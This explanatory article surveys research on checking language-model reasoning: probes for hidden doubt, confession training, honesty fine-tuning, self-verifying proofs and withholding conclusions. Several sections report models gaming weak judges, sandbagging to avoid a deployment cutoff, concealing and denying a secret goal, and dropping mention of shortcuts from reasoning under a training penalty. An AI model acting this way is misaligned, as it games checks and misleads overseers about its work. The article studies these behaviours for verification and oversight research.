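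| Method | Competition maths | Primary-school maths | Proofs | Calendar planning | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.486 | 0.125 |
| Asking Qwen whether the step is true | 0.164 | 0.059 | 0.172 | 0.490 | 0.263 |
| Uncertainty head, labels from DeepSeek R1 | 0.465 | 0.616 | 0.243 | 0.786 | 0.361 |
| Uncertainty head, labels from Qwen | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 | 0.779 | 0.404 |
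| A 7-billion-parameter scorer that reads the text | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 | 0.727 | 0.404 |

On primary-school maths, the uncertainty heads scored about ten times as high as guessing, while asking Qwen about each step was no better than guessing. The heads also worked on planning and science questions, though they were trained only on maths. So Qwen's activations contained information about its errors that asking it directly did not reveal.

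The two rows for uncertainty heads differ in which model labelled the training steps as right or wrong. The head trained on Qwen's own labels did about as well as the one trained on labels from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. Qwen may judge steps far better as an annotator than when it gives a single true-or-false reply, in which case a better prompt could have got it to identify many of the errors. But Qwen's individual labels may also have been unreliable, since a detector trained on thousands of noisy labels can average out much of the noise.

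The heads' success may not be evidence of private doubt, because the scorer in the last row of the table found errors about as well, and it is a separate model that sees only the written steps. A head with access to the activations may be learning to detect errors that are visible in the text. Combining the head and the scorer raised the score on primary-school maths to 0.674, so the head probably picks up something that the scorer misses. This is only moderate evidence, since two imperfect methods often do better together even when neither has special information.

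### Why a probe does not show that a model could report an error

A probe can detect signs of an error that the model may be unable to report, much as a blood test can reveal an iron deficiency that the patient can't feel. The probe learns from thousands of labelled examples which activation patterns accompany errors, and the model has had no such training on its own activations. The pattern might only reflect that a calculation is difficult, which predicts errors without identifying any particular one. Finding information in activations is also weak evidence that the model can report it, since probes can sometimes read a model's final answer before it has written any reasoning.

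*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) puts the gap between signal and words in mathematical terms. Let Zₜ be the model's internal assessment, at step t, of how reliable its reasoning is. This assessment may carry information about the answer Y that the text so far, sₜ₋₁, does not:

I(Y; Zₜ | sₜ₋₁) > 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The paper argues that the assessment can affect later reasoning only after the model puts it into words, as in "Wait, is that correct?"

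However, a model can also express doubt about a correct step. One of the paper's examples, from a small version of DeepSeek R1, is "Wait, 2023 is 7 multiplied by 17 squared, right?" The equation is correct, since 7 × 289 = 2,023. The claim that unwritten assessments have no effect may also be too strong. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that a model writing about its earlier answer can still draw on the activations behind that answer through its attention mechanism. To test whether this helps, they propose comparing a model's reports on its own work with its reports on another model's. If it reports equally well on both, it is probably just rereading the text.

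### Paying a model to admit its faults

A model might also be able to report a fault but have learned that admitting it lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this penalty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists every explicit and implicit objective the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model can keep the reward for a bad answer and get another reward for admitting what it did.

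Barak and colleagues explain why this should favour honesty even if the judge is easy to fool. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, tricking them earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a true account of the trick should succeed more often because it comes with easily checked evidence. This argument assumes that the model knows what it did.

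One experiment supports this. A model was trained to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and its judge was a weak model that was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at catching failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end of training they disclosed nearly all of the wrong word counts.

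In tests designed to provoke various kinds of misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of bad responses that go unconfessed would be higher (8.8% if half of all responses were bad, for example).

In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues had a judge sort confessions by whether they named the bad behaviour as a failure, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out or denied it. For most types of failure, training made the model more likely to name the behaviour as a failure, and the main change was that fewer confessions expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened. The exception was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, where full confessions seemed to become less common. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers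 but not that it did so because the prompt said a score above 50% would stop its deployment. When the model had behaved well, most of its confessions were accurate even before training.

According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to catching deliberate shortcuts than unnoticed mistakes. In the paint problem, a confession might list "leave out the doors and windows" as an objective and mark it as met, because the model did subtract them. It might also mention the second coat's coverage as an uncertainty. Both entries would be honest, but neither would reveal that the subtraction is wrong.

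### Reporting what the model believes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) describe the clearest example of a model withholding information it was asked for. They gave GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks and a system prompt with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these were far more expensive. The prompt told the model to keep the goal confidential. Every time they asked the model directly whether it had hidden goals, it said no.

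They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gives a false answer and admits this when asked, and in the other half it gives a true answer and confirms it. None of the conversations involves a secret goal, but the fine-tuned model admitted to its secret goals almost every time. When it had no secret goal, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when there are neither, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions brought out 28% to 100% of the goals' details, depending on the task.

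A second experiment helps explain what the model learned. Li and colleagues collected difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. They trained one version of the model to say that these answers were false, which was correct, and another to say that they were true, which was incorrect but matched what the model seemed to believe. The first version mostly lost its honesty about secret goals, while the second kept much of it.

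So the training appears to teach a model to report what it believes. This helps when a model knows about a problem and hides it, but a model that believes 120 − 14 is 116 will honestly report that step 2 is fine. Li and colleagues also note that their method only works if the model can put the relevant information into words. All the secret goals in their study were written in the prompt, so they were much easier to report than a goal or an error that exists only in the model's activations.

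### Training a model to find its own errors

Honesty training alone won't help a model detect errors it misses. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to find errors in mathematical proofs and to report them honestly. When they had a model write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

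Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier had to describe any flaws and predict the score, and it earned more reward the closer its prediction was. But it could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. With this check as part of the reward, the checking model's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores remained as accurate as before.

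They then trained the proof writer to add an assessment of its own work. If the response follows the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. If a proof has a fatal flaw, the model gets no reward for calling it perfect, but up to 0.24 for scoring it 0 and describing the flaw correctly. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. The model therefore gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it.

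The trained model's ratings separated its better proofs from its worse ones. Shao and colleagues gave it 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It made 32 separate attempts at each problem, with up to eight rounds of work per attempt. According to the verifier, the proofs that the model rated highest were much better than its average proof. However, the model had learned to agree with this verifier, so both could miss the same flaws.

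Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a competition problem completely, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof, although they don't give a rate. This result is more relevant to the weakest-step question, and it doesn't depend only on the verifier, because human experts graded the best competition proofs. It suggests that a model can learn to name its own errors without being told that its answer is wrong, at least in a field where a trained verifier can check each report. It is unclear whether the skill carries over to tasks such as legal arguments or household budgets.

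### Training that removes the admission

The same kind of reward can make a model leave more out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

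Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

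These figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything. The penalty discouraged certain words, and the model wrote fewer of them. But to someone reading only the reasoning, the model would have seemed to be taking fewer shortcuts.

The run involved shortcuts rather than honest mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about the weakest-step question. But training that penalizes expressions of doubt could plausibly have a similar effect, making a model less likely to write "Wait, is that correct?" without making it less likely to be wrong. Because users can't see how a model was trained, they can't assume its steps are sound just because its reasoning expresses no doubt.

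## Does leaving out the conclusion make the reasoning easier to check?

The weakest-step question relies on the model to report a fault. With the reasoning-only prompt, the model gives only its steps, and a reader works out what follows from them. This can expose a missing premise, but it can't expose a false step if the conclusion follows from it. The most similar experiments used other models as readers, so how well the technique works for people is largely unknown.

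### The procedure

1. The user asks for the reasoning in numbered steps and tells the model to stop before the conclusion.
2. The user works out what follows from the steps, or pastes them into a new conversation and has a fresh model do it. The prompt should allow the reply that nothing definite follows.
3. The user returns to the first conversation and asks for the conclusion.
4. The user compares the two conclusions.

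Suppose the caretaker asks whether Saturday's concert in the hall can go ahead, and the model writes:

1. The safety certificate allows 200 people in the hall when both exits are open.
2. The organisers have sold 170 tickets.
3. The band and the staff add another 20 people.
4. That makes 190 people in the hall.

The model concludes that the concert can go ahead. A caretaker who reads this first will probably find the argument complete, since 190 is less than 200. Without the conclusion, the caretaker has to finish the argument and can infer only that the concert is within the limit if both exits are open. No step establishes that they will be, so leaving out the conclusion has exposed a missing premise, which matters a great deal if builders have blocked one of the exits.

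Now suppose the model includes as a step the fact that both exits will be open, but has misread the certificate, which allows only 150 people. The caretaker works out that the concert can go ahead, which matches the model's conclusion, but both are wrong. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Comparing conclusions tests only whether the argument is valid, so the caretaker has to look at the certificate to find this error.

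A fresh model can also reach the same conclusion when the steps leave out something the conclusion needs. For example, it might assume that the exits will be open, because halls normally keep them open, and not mention the assumption. Asking for a conclusion based on the steps alone, along with a list of anything else the conclusion needs, helps reveal such gaps.

### Two designs from 2022

Researchers first separated reasoning from answers for a purpose other than checking the reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues used two prompts for each problem. The first ended with "Let's think step by step" and produced the reasoning. The second repeated the question and the reasoning, then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete.

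The second prompt was meant to get the answer in a usable format, not to check the argument. In the paper's example, Joe throws 25 punches a minute in a fight of five three-minute rounds. The reasoning already ends with 375 punches, so the second prompt only has to extract that number. Because the question is still in the model's context, the model could also ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again.

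Creswell and Shanahan (2022) raised this objection in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* and designed a system to avoid the problem. They defined a reasoning step as a set of selected statements plus an inference from them. A chain of steps is connected if every selected statement comes from the information supplied or from an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each inference follows logically from its selected statements.

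Their system divides the work between separately trained language models:

1. A selection model sees the question and the supplied statements. It picks statements by their labels, so it can't make up new ones.
2. An inference model sees only the selected statements, not the question, and writes what follows from them.
3. A third model sees the question and the latest inference and decides whether the question can now be answered. If not, the system goes back to selection. If it never gets far enough, it replies "Unknown".
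4. To answer a multiple-choice question, the third model picks the option closest to the last inference. At this point it no longer sees the question.

In one test on true-or-false logic problems, Creswell and Shanahan supplied the rules but left out the facts, so that no valid argument was possible. The accuracy of a version of their system without its search component fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because the system answered "Unknown". A model that wrote a proof and an answer in one pass fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%, so its answers evidently depended little on its proofs.

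Like this design, the reasoning-only prompt can allow the reply "Unknown" and leave out the question. A fresh model that sees the original problem may solve it independently. That would help in the paint problem, where the model would probably get 5 tins and expose the slip. But in the concert problem, a correct answer from a model that has read the certificate is little evidence that the four steps support that answer. Removing the question makes the test stricter but hides the information that would reveal a false premise. Creswell and Shanahan's system has the same limitation because it assumes the supplied statements are true.

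### What a visible conclusion does to a reader

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but replacing "roses" with "dogs" exposes the flaw. Language models show the same bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on short arguments of this kind, and most of them did better when the conclusion's plausibility matched the argument's validity.

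The most relevant figures for human readers come from *Critical or Compliant?*, in which 800 people each read a model's reasoning about a moral situation together with its verdict. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of readers reported an error, but only 39% did when it left out an important premise or inference. When the reasoning had no error, 15.5% still reported one. Readers agreed with the verdict almost as much with the omission as without it (4.0 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale).

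So the fault readers miss most often is the one the reasoning-only prompt is meant to expose. Readers who agreed with a verdict were also somewhat less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). Agreement may make people less critical, but noticing an error could equally make them agree less. All the readers saw the verdict, so we can't tell from the study whether hiding it would have helped.

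Models can even skip the steps altogether. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave open models finished solutions to primary-school maths problems, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24", and asked for the answer. Garcia corrupted the steps in some solutions, the answer line in others, and both in a third group. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5, 3B | Qwen3, 8B |
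|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupting the steps made almost no difference as long as the answer line was correct. The smaller model could use the steps. In another test, it solved 58% of the problems when it saw the steps without an answer line, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. But when Garcia added a wrong answer line to the same steps, the model gave that wrong answer 87% of the time.

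The position of the answer matters too. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question. Moving the conclusion away from the end might therefore help a user who can't remove it, though Garcia tested this on only one model.

Larger models repeated the wrong answer line less often. In the same format, the share of replies that repeated it fell to 6% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 1% for the 32-billion-parameter version, although Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, repeated it 30% of the time. Garcia tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters. The models also had to give an answer rather than look for faults, so these results don't show how well they would have checked the steps if asked.

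### Telling the reader that the answer is right

Yeadon and colleagues asked models to look for faults in 237 solutions, and the strongest models were among those most affected by what they were told about the answer. The solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. These models made all the errors themselves. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error.

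Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, each read the solutions several times, with varying information about the correct answer. Each time, the model had to judge whether the solution contained an error and, if so, identify the first wrong step. The table gives averages over the eight models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

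| What the reader saw | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions with the exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no reference answer | 0.614 | 20% |
| Whole solution, no reference answer | 0.637 | 26% |
| Whole solution, reference answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 29% |
| Whole solution, reference answer certified as correct | 0.796 | 38% |
| Certified answer revealed after the reader's first verdict | 0.783 | 42% |

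A program that ignored the steps and flagged a solution only if its answer differed from the certified one would outperform the readers, even though seeing the certified answer seems to make them much better at checking reasoning. The program would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss the other 24 flawed ones and raise no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

The readers' improvement came from the same kind of comparison. When they had the certified answer, they flagged a larger share of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, an increase of 30 percentage points. For flawed solutions with right answers, the share fell by 8 points, but there were only 24 of these, so the true change could be anything from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The prompt had warned the readers that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

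To test this directly, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same and changed the certificate. They gave seven of the readers 82 solutions with wrong answers, using a prompt that certified each wrong answer as correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true certificate and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a reader had identified the exact wrong step before it was given any reference answer. Readers accepted the solution in 98 of these cases with the false certificate, compared with 2 with the true one.

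Conversely, when the prompt presented a wrong answer as correct for 50 sound solutions, the share of those solutions flagged as wrong rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the reader identified the error as a step in the middle of the reasoning, not the conclusion. So when the prompt implies that a solution's answer is wrong, the reader will often name a "wrong step", and that step can look like the result of careful checking.

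Stronger models were no less affected by the false certificate. With it, Fable 5 flagged 19% of the solutions with wrong answers, down from 83% with no reference answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%. Trusting a certificate is partly reasonable, since a reliable one is good evidence. But certificates can be wrong by honest mistake. Of the 99 exam questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that they judged incorrect or physically defective. A user who asks for a check is therefore better off leaving out "I know the answer is right" unless they do know it, and even then the remark may make errors in the reasoning harder to find.

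In the experiment, readers named the exact step most often when they had given a verdict before seeing the certified answer. This supports working out a conclusion before looking at the model's, although the model's answer, unlike the one in the experiment, isn't certified.

In one of the 24 solutions, hiding the conclusion could make a flaw in the reasoning easier to notice. Part of the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model's reasoning was that the amplitude decreases, and its conclusion was "down". That is the right answer, because the mute's extra mass lowers the frequency, but the reasoning is about the wrong quantity. A reader who had only the steps would find nothing in them about the frequency. Such cases were rare. In 22 of the 24 solutions, the error was in an abandoned or repaired line of thought, a side remark,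 or a calculation that didn't affect the answer.

### Readers who don't see the conclusion

Whenever readers in the physics study saw a whole solution, they also saw its conclusion. The condition in the first row of the table came closest to hiding it. In that condition, readers judged each step after seeing only the problem and the earlier steps, so they saw the conclusion only at the last step. A solution counted as flagged if the reader objected to any step.

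The readers did slightly worse when they judged each step separately. They missed 42% of the flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they saw everything, and named the exact step less often. False alarms varied widely between readers, with DeepSeek V4 Flash flagging about 82% of the sound solutions and Fable 5 about 3%. Both raised more false alarms when they saw the whole solution (92% and 4%), even though judging steps separately creates more chances for them. The rate for the whole group, inferred from the published averages, was about 35% in both conditions, so most of the loss came from missed errors.

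This is weak evidence against hiding the conclusion, because the readers also couldn't see any of the later steps. GPT-4.1-mini lacked them too when it scored single steps for Mavi and colleagues. The reasoning-only prompt keeps all the steps and removes only the conclusion.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, came closer to the full procedure. They had five open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, work on 100 medical calculations, each based on a patient's notes. Another model, o4-mini, then deleted from their reasoning every sentence that stated the answer and left the rest unchanged. The other models received the remaining text in place of their own reasoning and had to produce an answer.

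Sharing the reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%. Accuracy rose much less, from an average of 29% with no reasoning to between 37% and 39% with stripped reasoning from one of the three larger models. Reasoning from either of the two smaller models lowered the average to 23% or 24%. GPT-OSS 20B got 45% of the calculations right with no reasoning, but only 24% when it continued from the smallest model's steps.

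So the fresh models often followed faulty steps to the same wrong answer, as the caretaker did with the misread certificate. A fresh model's agreement is evidence that the steps lead to the conclusion, but only weak evidence that the conclusion is true. The setup may exaggerate the problem, because the steps appeared where a model's own reasoning normally goes. A model might be more critical if a user gave it the steps and asked it to look for gaps. Pal and colleagues also had 15 researchers rate how clear the reasoning was, but the researchers didn't have to work out the answers.

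Arguments often reveal their conclusions before stating them, which makes it hard to decide where to cut. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, gave five reasoning models short puzzles along with reasoning written by a model that had seen the correct answer. The models got 77% of the puzzles right when the reasoning included the answer and 58% when a placeholder replaced it. When the researchers removed every sentence that revealed the answer, accuracy fell to 46%, compared with 28% for the puzzle alone.

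The drop from 58% to 46% may have occurred because the deleted sentences were hints that let the models guess the answer, or because they were steps the argument needed. The same two possibilities arise in the paint problem. If the text stops after "21.1 ÷ 4 = 5.3", the reader only has to round up, so a match proves almost nothing. If it stops after the 21.1 litres, the reader also has to divide by the tin size, which is a better test but only works if the steps include the tin size. When a reader can't reach the conclusion, the user should first check whether the cut removed something the reader needed.

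Removing the conclusion also doesn't change how the model produced the steps. The model may have reached its answer before writing the first step. The steps could then lead a reader to that answer without being the reason the model gave it.

### Whether there is one weak step to find

Even experts who see the full solution often disagree about where its reasoning goes wrong. Before the main physics study, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, and chose steps no more than one apart 64% of the time. The main source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solution includes an approach that is later dropped.

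The main study compared the physicists' labels with a separate set from a debate between two language models. The two sets matched in 51% of the solutions where both marked a step, compared with the 15% expected from picking steps at random. The experts and models were clearly responding to something in the text, but which step counts as "correct" depends partly on the rule for choosing it.

This explains some, but not all, of the readers' low scores. On the 19 solutions where the physicists and the debating models both chose the step marked in the final label, readers without a reference answer found that step 38% of the time, compared with 26% over all flawed solutions. Counting a neighbouring step as correct raised their scores no more than it would have for a reader picking steps at random, so most of their wrong choices were not near misses.

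The concert argument has the same ambiguity. One careful reader might name step 1 as the weak point because it introduces the condition about the exits. Another might name step 4 because the argument ends there without returning to that condition. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, no step is wrong, since all four statements are true. Both readers would still tell the caretaker to check the exits.

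## Does leaving out the conclusion stop a model from arguing toward an answer it already has?

A model that leaves out its conclusion may still be arguing toward an answer it already has. Suppose it leaned toward "yes, the concert can go ahead" before writing anything. It may then have chosen its steps about the tickets, the staff and the certificate because they support a yes. This is post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes to support an answer it has already settled on. It can hide a weak step, because premises chosen to fit the answer will lead to it even if one of them is false or a premise that counts against the answer is missing.

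A model that already has the right answer to an easy question can still write a sound argument for it. Having an answer early is a problem when the answer is wrong and the model distorts its steps to fit it.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer in models' activations just before the reasoning began. They tested five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement fitted a short logic puzzle.

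For each model and task, they used 500 examples to build a probe from a difference between two averages:

w = (average activations before a "yes") − (average activations before a "no")

A new question scores high if its activations point in the same direction as w. The table gives the AUROC of these scores for predicting whether the model will answer "yes" or "no". The accuracy figures are averages over the five models, and the other columns give the range across models.

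| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe | Answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% |
| Social acceptability | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% |
| Sport | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% |
| Logic puzzles | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% |

The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for the logic puzzles, where the models probably worked out more of the answer while writing.

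The last column comes from a test in which Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with three dots. Most answers stayed the same, so the models seldom needed the written reasoning. This doesn't prove that the answer came first, because a model that can answer from the question alone might still settle on its answer only at the end. The early answers also weren't final, since 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed when the researchers swapped in reasoning that supported the opposite answer.

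To find out whether the direction w influences the answer, they added it to the model's activations x while the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". This technique, called steering, often flipped correct answers, and it flipped more of them than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w. Random pushes still flipped up to about half the answers, which is what guessing would produce. The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have caused some of the flips by directly affecting the last few words. The experiment is good evidence that w carries information about the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had decided before it started reasoning.

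### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

The steered models defended their wrong answers in two characteristic ways. Sometimes they invented a premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. Other times they stated true premises and drew a conclusion that doesn't follow. In one puzzle, a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep. The steered model correctly deduced that the sports car is older than the wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car is the newest.

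GPT-5-mini judged whether each steered response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. These are its verdicts on a random sample of 200:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one premise false | 47 | 108 |

Both problems appeared in more than half the sample. Some of this is damage from the steering, since incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger. The judge was also imperfect. When it classified the responses again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, and the five responses it called sound all had wrong answers.

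The reasoning-only prompt works well for catching a conclusion that doesn't follow from the steps. A reader who sees only the steps about the three vehicles will conclude that the sports car is the oldest, and will notice the conflict when the model answers that it is the newest. The prompt doesn't help catch invented premises. Like the misread certificate, they lead the reader to the same wrong answer as the model.

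Comparing conclusions could therefore have exposed at most 148 of the 200 wrong answers. The share may be much lower for ordinary errors, because these 200 came from small models under artificial pressure. The classification also has no category for premises that are true but one-sided. If the model in the concert problem had left out the condition about the exits because it counted against answering yes, every remaining premise would be true and the conclusion would seem to follow.

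An early answer can also be right when the reasoning is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of research on whether written reasoning reflects how models reach their answers, describes models that make an error in one step and later correct it without saying so. In the paint problem, such a model would write 116 m² and still answer 5 tins. A caretaker who used only the steps would buy 6. Asking for the model's conclusion afterwards would reveal the mismatch, so it is worth doing even if the reader trusts their own deduction more.

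### How early the answer settles

How early a model settles on an answer depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning before the first sentence and after each sentence. Each time, they inserted the marker that normally ends the reasoning and had the model answer at once. This let them track how the answer changed as the reasoning grew. The table shows how often it never changed.

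| Task | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 30B | GPT-OSS, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 68% | 56% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 60% | 75% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19% | 31% | 10% |

Datta and colleagues report that the smallest model's answer changed in only 32% of cases, after they smoothed out changes that lasted just a few sentences. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because only 500 of their 3,500 examples were numeric problems. They found that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed.

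Garcia's other experiments concerned finished solutions, but one used nearly the same method while models were still writing and got what looks like the opposite result. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered 1.5% of 200 primary-school maths problems correctly before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with its complete reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version improved just as gradually. But these were numeric problems, and Datta and colleagues also found that most answers to such problems changed during the reasoning.

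The two studies also count different things. Garcia counted only correct answers, which leaves out the case readers have most reason to worry about, where a model settles on a wrong answer at the start and then defends it. Datta and colleagues counted unchanged answers whether they were right or wrong, but an unchanged answer isn't necessarily settled. For multiple-choice questions, their method records the option with the highest probability. If that option rises from 30% to 99% during the reasoning, the reasoning has made the model much more confident, even though the recorded answer never changed. Text after the last change may also be a useful check on the answer, not just an explanation of it.

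In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the methods the same and varied the difficulty. They studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe and by forcing the model to answer. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and name the answer it had committed to, if any. Gemini was in much the same position as someone reading reasoning with the conclusion left out.

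On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could identify from the text where the reasoning was going. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually, along with Gemini's. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe and Gemini improved as the reasoning grew, so a value near 0 means they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning may have followed an early answer even on hard questions.

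How well the final answer can be predicted at the start depends on the model as well as the task. On the same general-knowledge questions, prediction was easier in larger models, probably because they know more of the answers outright. Training to reason at length may have the opposite effect. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was much less accurate than in the chat models on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than a random push.

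Boppana and colleagues found that passages where the model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the likely answer. Such a passage is therefore some evidence that the model did not fix its answer in advance. It is less clear that the change happened when the text suggests, because their results on timing were inconsistent.

### Decoding an answer that the model has not decided

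*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes a further problem with probes. A model often mentions several candidate answers in its reasoning before it picks one. Just before it writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that finds an answer at that point may have detected only the next word, not a decision.

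One experiment tested this on puzzles with several named candidates, using responses that ended in the right answer. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one, one probe was used to predict the candidate it was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from 39% four tokens before to 86% one token before.

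But the result reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions. The final answer was much easier to predict than the next option the model would mention, and the probe predicted it well above the baseline even before the reasoning had referred to any option. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task, the positions and the probe between the two experiments, and their attempt to separate these factors failed, so they can't say which one reversed the result.

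Their objection is weaker against the probes of Cox and colleagues, which read the activations before the first word of the reasoning, usually well before the answer. But those probes may be detecting a general impression rather than a decision. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into words, the results for the anachronism task included terms such as "impossible". The difference may not matter much to a reader, since a strong impression that something is impossible could slant the model's choice of premises just as a decision would.

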